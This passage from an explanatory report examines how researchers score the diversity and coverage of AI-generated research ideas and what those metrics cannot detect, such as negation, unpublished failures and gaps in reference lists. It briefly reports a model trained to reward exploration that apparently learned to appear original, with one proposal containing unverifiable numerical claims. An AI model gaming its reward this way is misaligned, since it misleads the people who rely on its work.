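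Training can also change the range of a model's ideas. Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, trained Qwen3-8B to write long-term research proposals from the titles of US National Science Foundation grants. "Night science" means the loose, intuitive side of research, as opposed to the orderly testing of hypotheses. Before writing, the model can search for papers, simulate a debate with other experts or reverse an assumption. It also chooses how adventurous each step should be, such as whether to simulate a debate with a close colleague or with someone from a distant field.

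The model learned by trial and error from a reward based on how far each proposal departed from earlier work and how feasible and relevant to the title it was. Kargupta and colleagues then sorted the proposals using categories from Chen, Zhao and Cohan's taxonomy. Their "paradigm coverage" score, the effective number of categories divided by seven, rose from 0.738 for the original model to 0.943 for the trained one, or from 5.2 effective categories to 6.6. A similar score for types of contribution rose from 0.370 to 0.425.

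The increase is more convincing because the reward never compared proposals with each other, so the model was not trained directly for coverage. But most of the increase did not depend on the adjustable levels of adventurousness, since a version trained with the same reward and actions but without those levels reached 0.888.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan report entropies for all their human papers that correspond to a coverage of about 0.87 for reasons and 0.86 for methods. The trained model's proposals are therefore spread somewhat more evenly than those papers. The comparison is loose because the papers mix machine learning with natural science, while the grants are for computer science, engineering and mathematics. Evenly spread proposals could also still fall into different categories from those people use. The untrained Qwen3-8B also scored higher here than in Chen, Zhao and Cohan's study, where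 its entropies correspond to about 0.51 and 0.60. This suggests that short grant titles produce a wider range of research moves than lists of related papers, although the two studies used different prompts and formats.

Kargupta and colleagues also tried rewarding exploration directly, crediting the model for each step that introduced a new direction and for how much each step contributed to the final proposal. A language model rated individual proposals as more original, but paradigm coverage fell to 0.853. Coverage of contribution types fell to 0.362, slightly below the untrained model. The trained model may have learned a few reliable ways to appear original and repeated them. In one example about online lectures, it proposed planting errors for students to find. The idea was distinctive, but the proposal included unverifiable numerical claims.

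The evidence that the wider range has scientific value is weak. The researchers compared each proposal with a reference that GPT-5.1 had reconstructed from the funded project's summary, outcomes and later papers. A language model trained to predict citations ranked the trained model's proposal above the reference in 29.9% of cases, compared with 0.5% for the original model's. Another language model rated it more original than the reference in 56.3% of cases, up from 2.5%. These are large improvements, but the citation model still ranked the reference higher in most cases. In a small check, people agreed with the language models 76.7% of the time on impact and 72.4% on originality, when guessing would give about 50%.

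Nobody carried out the proposals. Kargupta and colleagues write that experts and experiments must still establish the value of unfamiliar ideas, and the ICML researchers call answering the same question the most important next step for their own work. A useful trial would give two teams of agents the same budget, but give one a wide set of proposals and the other a narrow set. Specialists would then judge the finished research without knowing which team produced it.

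## What can a coverage metric not detect by construction?

Researchers calculate coverage and diversity scores from the ideas, a way of representing them and, for coverage, a reference set. If a feature of the field is missing from all of these, it can't affect the score, so neither a better formula nor a larger sample will reveal it. Some of these omissions are harmless, but others can hide the neglected questions that people use the scores to find.

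### Where the ideas are

Mean pairwise distance, nearest-neighbour distance and the Vendi score use only the similarities between pairs of ideas, so they don't show which part of the research space the ideas are in. Rotating all the embeddings together around the origin changes their positions but not the angles between them, so the scores stay the same.

Suppose three proposals point in the directions 10°, 30° and 70° on a flat map, and a neglected question lies at 20°. Rotating the proposals by 100° moves them to 110°, 130° and 170°. Their mean pairwise cosine distance is 0.265 both before and after the rotation, but the cosine distance from the neglected question to the nearest proposal rises from 0.015 to 1.

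One hundred proposals about medication for older people could have the same pairwise distances as 100 about home design. A diversity score based on those distances wouldn't change if a lab's agents moved from one subject to the other, even if the lab needed work on both. The ICML researchers found a mild version of this when two ways of prompting got similar scores but produced ideas in somewhat different parts of the embedding space.

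This insensitivity is deliberate. *Metric Space Magnitude for Evaluating the Diversity of Latent Representations* (2023) requires, at a minimum, that a diversity measure give two sets with identical internal distances the same score. That is reasonable for a measure of spread, which should not depend on the subject matter.

A few of the 21 scores that Su and colleagues tested don't rely on pairwise similarities. One averages how much the embeddings vary along each axis of the space. Rotating the embeddings can change this score, but shifting them all by the same vector can't, so the score doesn't measure location either. A lab that cares about location needs to report what the ideas are about, or how far they are from a reference set.

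### Regions missing from the list

A coverage score depends only on where the AI ideas fall relative to the reference list. Two fields with the same AI ideas and the same list will therefore get the same score, even if the worthwhile regions missing from the list are different in each field.

For example, suppose a model's proposals on preventing falls reach five of the six topics on a health agency's list, for a coverage of 83%. If only two other topics are worth studying, the model has reached five of eight, or 63%. If 54 others are worth studying, it has reached five of 60, or 8%. The agency would calculate 83% in both cases.

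A coverage metric cannot detect a region that both the reference list and the proposals leave out. If only the list leaves it out, a proposal that fits nothing on the list suggests that the list is incomplete. The estimators borrowed from ecology don't solve this problem, because they predict what else the same model would produce. Using the following year's papers as the list adds only what people took up within a year.

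Software testers have the same problem with code coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests run. Google Testing Blog's *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (2008) gives an example in which a function can report a fatal error, a recoverable error or success. The program handles the fatal error but mistakenly treats everything else as success. Tests of the fatal error and of success run every line, so coverage is 100%. A test of the recoverable error would expose the bug, but it looks redundant because it doesn't increase coverage.

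A lab could make a similar mistake if it kept only the proposals that increased its coverage score. Proposals on unlisted topics never increase it, so the lab would discard the ideas that could have revealed gaps in its list.

### Why human reference sets have gaps too

Replacing a short list with thousands of human papers narrows these gaps, but papers also leave things out. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* describes two kinds of knowledge that are rarely published. One is practical know-how, such as which published recipes for a battery material don't work as described. The other is knowledge of failures. For example, several groups may have tried a family of materials and dropped it without publishing a negative result.

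Those unpublished failures can be valuable. The same paper cites a 2016 project in which a machine learning model trained on failed attempts from laboratory records chose better conditions for making new compounds than experienced chemists did. A reference set of only published papers would contain none of those attempts.

People also leave out ideas they believe are impossible. In 1982, Dan Shechtman observed a crystal with five-fold symmetry, which the accepted theory ruled out for periodic crystals. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for years, and he did not receive the Nobel Prize for it until 2011. A taxonomy built from the crystallography papers of 1981 would have had no category for such a material, so a proposal to look for one would have added nothing to coverage. A referee might also have rejected it as a mistake.

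Finally, researchers tend to study what they can measure. In the battery example, it is easier to score how well a material conducts ions than how easily a factory could make it or how anyone would recycle it. AI may strengthen this tendency, because it works best where data are plentiful. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* cites an analysis of 41.3 million papers. In that analysis, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, but AI adoption reduced the range of topics studied by 4.63%.

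As more scientists use AI to choose their questions, the human reference set that AI is compared against will contain more of the questions AI tends to suggest. A model's coverage of that set could then rise without any change in the model.

### Differences within a category

A coverage metric based on a taxonomy counts all the ideas in a category as the same, so it can't detect differences between them. Friedman and Dieng found that some image-generation models produced images from every category in a labelled dataset, but their images were less diverse than the dataset's own images, as measured by the Vendi score.

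For research ideas, the lost detail is often what matters most. Si and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could reconstruct human research decisions. They turned each human idea, which was hidden from the agent, into a checklist. The agent's best idea for each paper fully matched 42% of the items about the research problem, but only 16% of those about the gap in existing work and 12% of those about the method. A metric based on a taxonomy of problems would credit the agent for many ideas that share little else with the human ones. The agent also received a general research direction, which probably made the problem easier to identify than the method.

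Adding categories recovers some of the detail, but splitting or merging categories also changes the score. However fine the categories are, the metric cannot detect differences within them. Some kinds of research also have no category of their own. For example, none of the 14 categories that Chen, Zhao and Cohan used is for studies showing that an effect is absent. Their labeller would probably put such a study under empirical mapping, along with benchmarks and datasets.

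### Missing null hypotheses

A null hypothesis states that there is no effect, difference or relationship, such as "this drug does not change the risk of falling". To check how often people and AI models propose null hypotheses, Bao and colleagues trained a classifier on 2,000 example sentences and applied it to the hypotheses from 26 models and from the same papers' human authors.

People seldom proposed null hypotheses, and every model proposed them even less often, including the systems that could search the web and the reasoning models, whose hypotheses covered a wider region than those of other models. A model can therefore produce more diverse hypotheses and still almost never propose that something doesn't work.

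Bao and colleagues attribute this to the models' training text. Scientists are more likely to publish an effect than its absence, and a model that learns from their papers may make null claims (claims of no effect) even rarer. In 39 million papers on medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025, about three-quarters of the abstracts contained no null claim. That share had been falling before ChatGPT's release but rose afterwards in both fields, though the timing doesn't prove that AI caused the rise.

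Some of the gap between models and people may come from the study's design. The models had to answer a puzzle, such as why group loans have higher repayment rates than individual ones, which assumes there is an effect to explain. The human hypotheses came from finished papers, and some authors may have worded theirs after seeing a null result. The classifier also relies on words such as "no effect". It was 99.5% accurate on its example sentences, but a language model wrote those, and real papers may express the same claim less directly. These are reasons to doubt the size of the gap more than its existence, since all 26 models differed from people in the same direction.

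An embedding-based diversity score could easily miss this gap, because adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning but changes few of its words. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) compared "Global warming is real" with three other sentences, using a standard MPNet embedding model and a version they had retrained on examples of negation and uncertainty.

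| Sentence compared with "Global warming is real" | Standard model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| "Global warming is a hoax." | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| "There is no doubt that global warming is real." | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| A sentence that calls the evidence for global warming insufficient | 0.72 | 0.58 |

The standard model gives the contradiction a higher similarity score than the sentence that agrees. A researcher using the common duplicate threshold of 0.80 would count "real" and "a hoax" as one idea. Bao and colleagues also measured similarity with an MPNet model, so they needed the separate classifier to find the shortage of null hypotheses.

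Newer embedding models have the same problem. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares a headline about polar bear DNA helping to fight obesity with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine models placed the negation closer to the headline than the paraphrase was, and the ninth gave them the same score. The models aren't completely insensitive to negation, though. Across many sentence pairs that people had rated very similar, they placed the paraphrase closer than the negation 77% of the time.

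In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025), a correct scientific answer and its negation also had very similar embeddings. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) reports that models that match text to audio are better at retaining which sounds a sentence mentions than which one it negates.

An embedding may contain information that cosine similarity hardly reflects. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) finds that, in a model that matches text to images, adding "not" moves the embeddings of different concepts in a fairly consistent direction. The average shift is 31% of an embedding's length. If the original and negated embeddings both have length 1, their cosine similarity is still about 0.95, close to the maximum of 1.

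Retraining helps, but it can make the embeddings worse at other tasks. Truong and colleagues raised the score from 8% to 41% on a test of ranking documents for contrasting queries, where guessing would score 25%, but the score on a test of grouping texts by subject fell from 44 to 37. A lab that uses embeddings to group proposals by topic is probably better off keeping the ordinary model and counting null hypotheses separately.

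An embedding can lose other features besides negation. *StructSim* (2026) suggests that embedding a whole idea may blur which parts are central, so two proposals can look alike because of their wording or a minor component. For example, two fall-prevention proposals might look alike because both describe a phone app in detail, even though one depends on balance training and the other on changing medication.

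Embeddings also capture some writing style, so they may exaggerate the diversity gap between people and AI. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* argues that people express similar ideas in varied words, while models express different ideas in uniform language.

### Measuring tools with the same blind spots

An embedding model or LLM labeller may have been trained on much the same text as the model that generated the ideas. If a concept is rare in that text, the generating model is unlikely to propose it, and the embedding model or labeller is unlikely to recognise it.

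Suppose an experienced physiotherapist can tell from how people sit down who is likely to fall soon, but nobody has written about this skill. A model probably won't propose studying it. If a person does, the labeller may file the proposal under "exercise" because it mentions physiotherapy. The comparison would then show no difference between the human and AI proposals, even though the human set contains an idea that the AI set lacks.

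Chen, Zhao and Cohan used GPT-5.4-mini both to write ideas and to label the ideas from every source, and they used a Qwen embedding model to compare Qwen's ideas with others. The results show no sign that either tool was biased toward ideas from its own model family. On the reasons axis, GPT-5.4-mini's ideas were the second furthest from the human distribution among the nine models, and Qwen's ideas were less similar to the human ones than DeepSeek's were. Even without such bias, a shared blind spot could affect ideas from every source.

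There is better evidence that models judge ideas differently from specialists. Bao and colleagues collected 25,139 sets of ratings from scientists, who scored AI-generated hypotheses based on their own papers for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. Three language models then rated the same hypotheses. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any of these criteria. The models gave mostly middling to good scores and rarely used the extremes. Bao and colleagues warn that agreement between AI judges and AI generators may reflect shared assumptions rather than shared standards.

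These ratings concern quality, and assigning a topic is easier than judging whether an idea is new, so a labeller could judge novelty poorly and still assign topics well. The risk of misclassification is greatest for unusual ideas, which a coverage audit most needs to classify correctly.

### Depth of work

Most coverage scores count proposals, so a paragraph about a topic counts as much as a ten-year research programme. Weighting proposals by experiments or computing power helps, but a badly designed study can also take a lot of money and effort.

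Si and colleagues tested the next step by giving agents the ideas from the human papers and asking them to plan the experiments. On a scale from 0 to 1, the plans scored 0.52 for matching the human objectives but only 0.31 for matching the experimental set-up. The agents often chose popular models and standard measures instead of designing tests for the particular question. A different plan can be as good as the human one, so these scores don't directly measure quality. Still, they show that an agent can work from the same idea as human researchers without planning the experiments those researchers thought it needed.

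The gap between proposing an idea and carrying it out is especially wide in laboratory science. An agent can suggest a new battery material in seconds, but simulating its stability on a computer might take hours and would give only an approximate answer, and making it could take months. Ten agents that each suggest a material in a different chemical family would cover ten categories on a coverage metric, even if nobody made any of them.

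### Worthless and vital regions

An unweighted coverage score treats every category as equally important. Suppose research on preventing falls is divided into six categories, and one model's proposals miss only exercise while another's miss only footwear. Both models cover five of the six, or 83%. If better exercise programmes could prevent 40% of the avoidable falls and better footwear 3%, weighting the categories by their benefit would lower the first model's score to 60% and raise the second's to 97%.

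These percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to find for a field that nobody has explored. The categories that most need attention may be those whose value is least certain. Weighting by published papers or funding would not help, because neglected topics would get low weights just for being neglected.

Coverage metrics also penalize justified gaps. A taxonomy of energy research could include perpetual motion, and a model that sensibly proposed nothing on that topic would get a lower coverage score. Normalized entropy has the same problem, since a system could raise its score by moving proposals from promising topics to hopeless ones.

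A coverage metric cannot distinguish a topic nobody has thought of from one that five laboratories tried and abandoned, because both appear as gaps in the data. Bao and colleagues mention the informal lists of failed approaches that circulate within laboratories and never enter training data. An automated researcher without access to those lists could spend months filling a gap that people had good reason to leave. A public record of abandoned projects would help both people and agents tell the two kinds of gap apart.

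### Hiding a discovery

One way to look for gaps beyond a list is to hide a known finding and check whether the system reaches it. *Reconstruction* (Chen, Fei and colleagues, 2026) did this with 643 papers from machine learning and five natural sciences. For each one, a model received the titles and abstracts of the work that the hidden paper cited, and proposed five hypotheses. Other models then judged whether each hypothesis matched the hidden paper's idea.

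The best of seven models, Claude Opus 4.8, matched the hidden idea with 13.3% of its hypotheses. When four models reviewed each other's hypotheses and chose among them in a tournament, the match rate rose to 36.0%. The tournament rate was 31.1% for papers that appeared after all the models' training data ended, which the models could not have memorised. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain most of their success.

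The match rate is a poor measure of coverage. The models had to give five distinct hypotheses, but a system could score 100% only if all five matched the same hidden idea. A rate of 13.3% could mean that about two-thirds of the papers had one match each, or that 13.3% of the papers had five. The share of papers with at least one match would be a better measure of coverage.

The reading list also gives a strong hint about the idea, because the human authors chose what to cite after they had it. *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* (2026) avoids this by giving a system papers on each of 50 machine learning topics in two-month batches and comparing its hypotheses with later papers. The system produced an average of 17.3 hypotheses per topic, of which 5.8% (about one per topic) matched later work. A model that received each batch in a single prompt produced 13.7 per topic, of which 3.0% (about 0.4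 per topic) matched.

Another version tests whether a system can find the earlier work behind a later discovery. *MOOSE-Star* (2026) had a model search 3,035 candidates for the one that inspired each of 200 papers published in October 2025. The model ranked the right candidate in the top 25 for 20% of the papers, in the top 50 for 28% and in the top 100 for 29%. Doubling the list from 50 to 100 added almost nothing, so for most of the papers the inspiration was probably far outside the region the model was searching.

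Models trained only on old text could extend these tests to much earlier discoveries. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several whose training text ends between 1875 and 1930. A researcher could prompt such a model for hypotheses and check whether any resemble later discoveries, with little risk that its training text described them. But the models are small by current standards, so failing to anticipate a discovery might only show that they aren't very capable.

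All these tests hide single papers or ideas. To test for larger gaps, an auditor could hide a whole research agenda by removing its papers from everything the system reads and its name from every prompt. The agenda should have started after the model's training cutoff, or the model might reproduce it from its training data. If a system missed eight out of ten hidden agendas, the auditor could reasonably suspect that it was missing unknown ones too.

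A test that hides known discoveries from a system and checks whether it proposes them can only cover what people have already found. A system that proposed a better idea instead of the hidden one would fail. A system could also recover every hidden research agenda and still miss an area of research that no person has ever considered.

### People and other models as a check

Reading the ideas that a labeller can't classify is an easy way to find missing categories. Chen, Zhao and Cohan allowed for such ideas only while drafting their taxonomy, but their labeller recorded a confidence level for each label, so a reviewer could start with the least confident ones. This kind of review can reveal good ideas that don't fit the taxonomy, but not ideas that were confidently put in the wrong category or regions where the system proposed nothing.

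Labellers from several model families can expose the quirks of any one model. In the *Reconstruction* tournament, four models judged the final hypotheses, and none judged its own. Claude and GPT accepted matches more readily than Kimi and GLM did, so the match rate from a single judge would have depended on which model was used. Human reviewers can also use such disagreements to decide what to check. Agreement is less informative, because models from different companies propose similar hypotheses and may overlook similar things.

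Outside experts can name gaps that neither the list nor the models contain, but few people have asked them to do so systematically. The 2024 review of technical AI safety restored a missing agenda after a researcher commented, but that depended on the right person noticing the omission. Bao and colleagues had a much better opportunity, since 6,749 of the 112,101 scientists they invited rated AI hypotheses about their own papers. The study didn't ask these scientists which plausible explanation was missing. Adding that question would have produced thousands of expert judgements about gaps.

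The experts should answer before they read the AI proposals, which could otherwise influence their answers. They should also come from more than one field. In the same survey, scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, even after Bao and colleagues controlled for the scientists' ratings of each idea's quality. A panel of specialists with similar training could therefore overlook the same region as the reference set. For research on preventing falls, the auditor might also ask home carers, architects and older people who have fallen.
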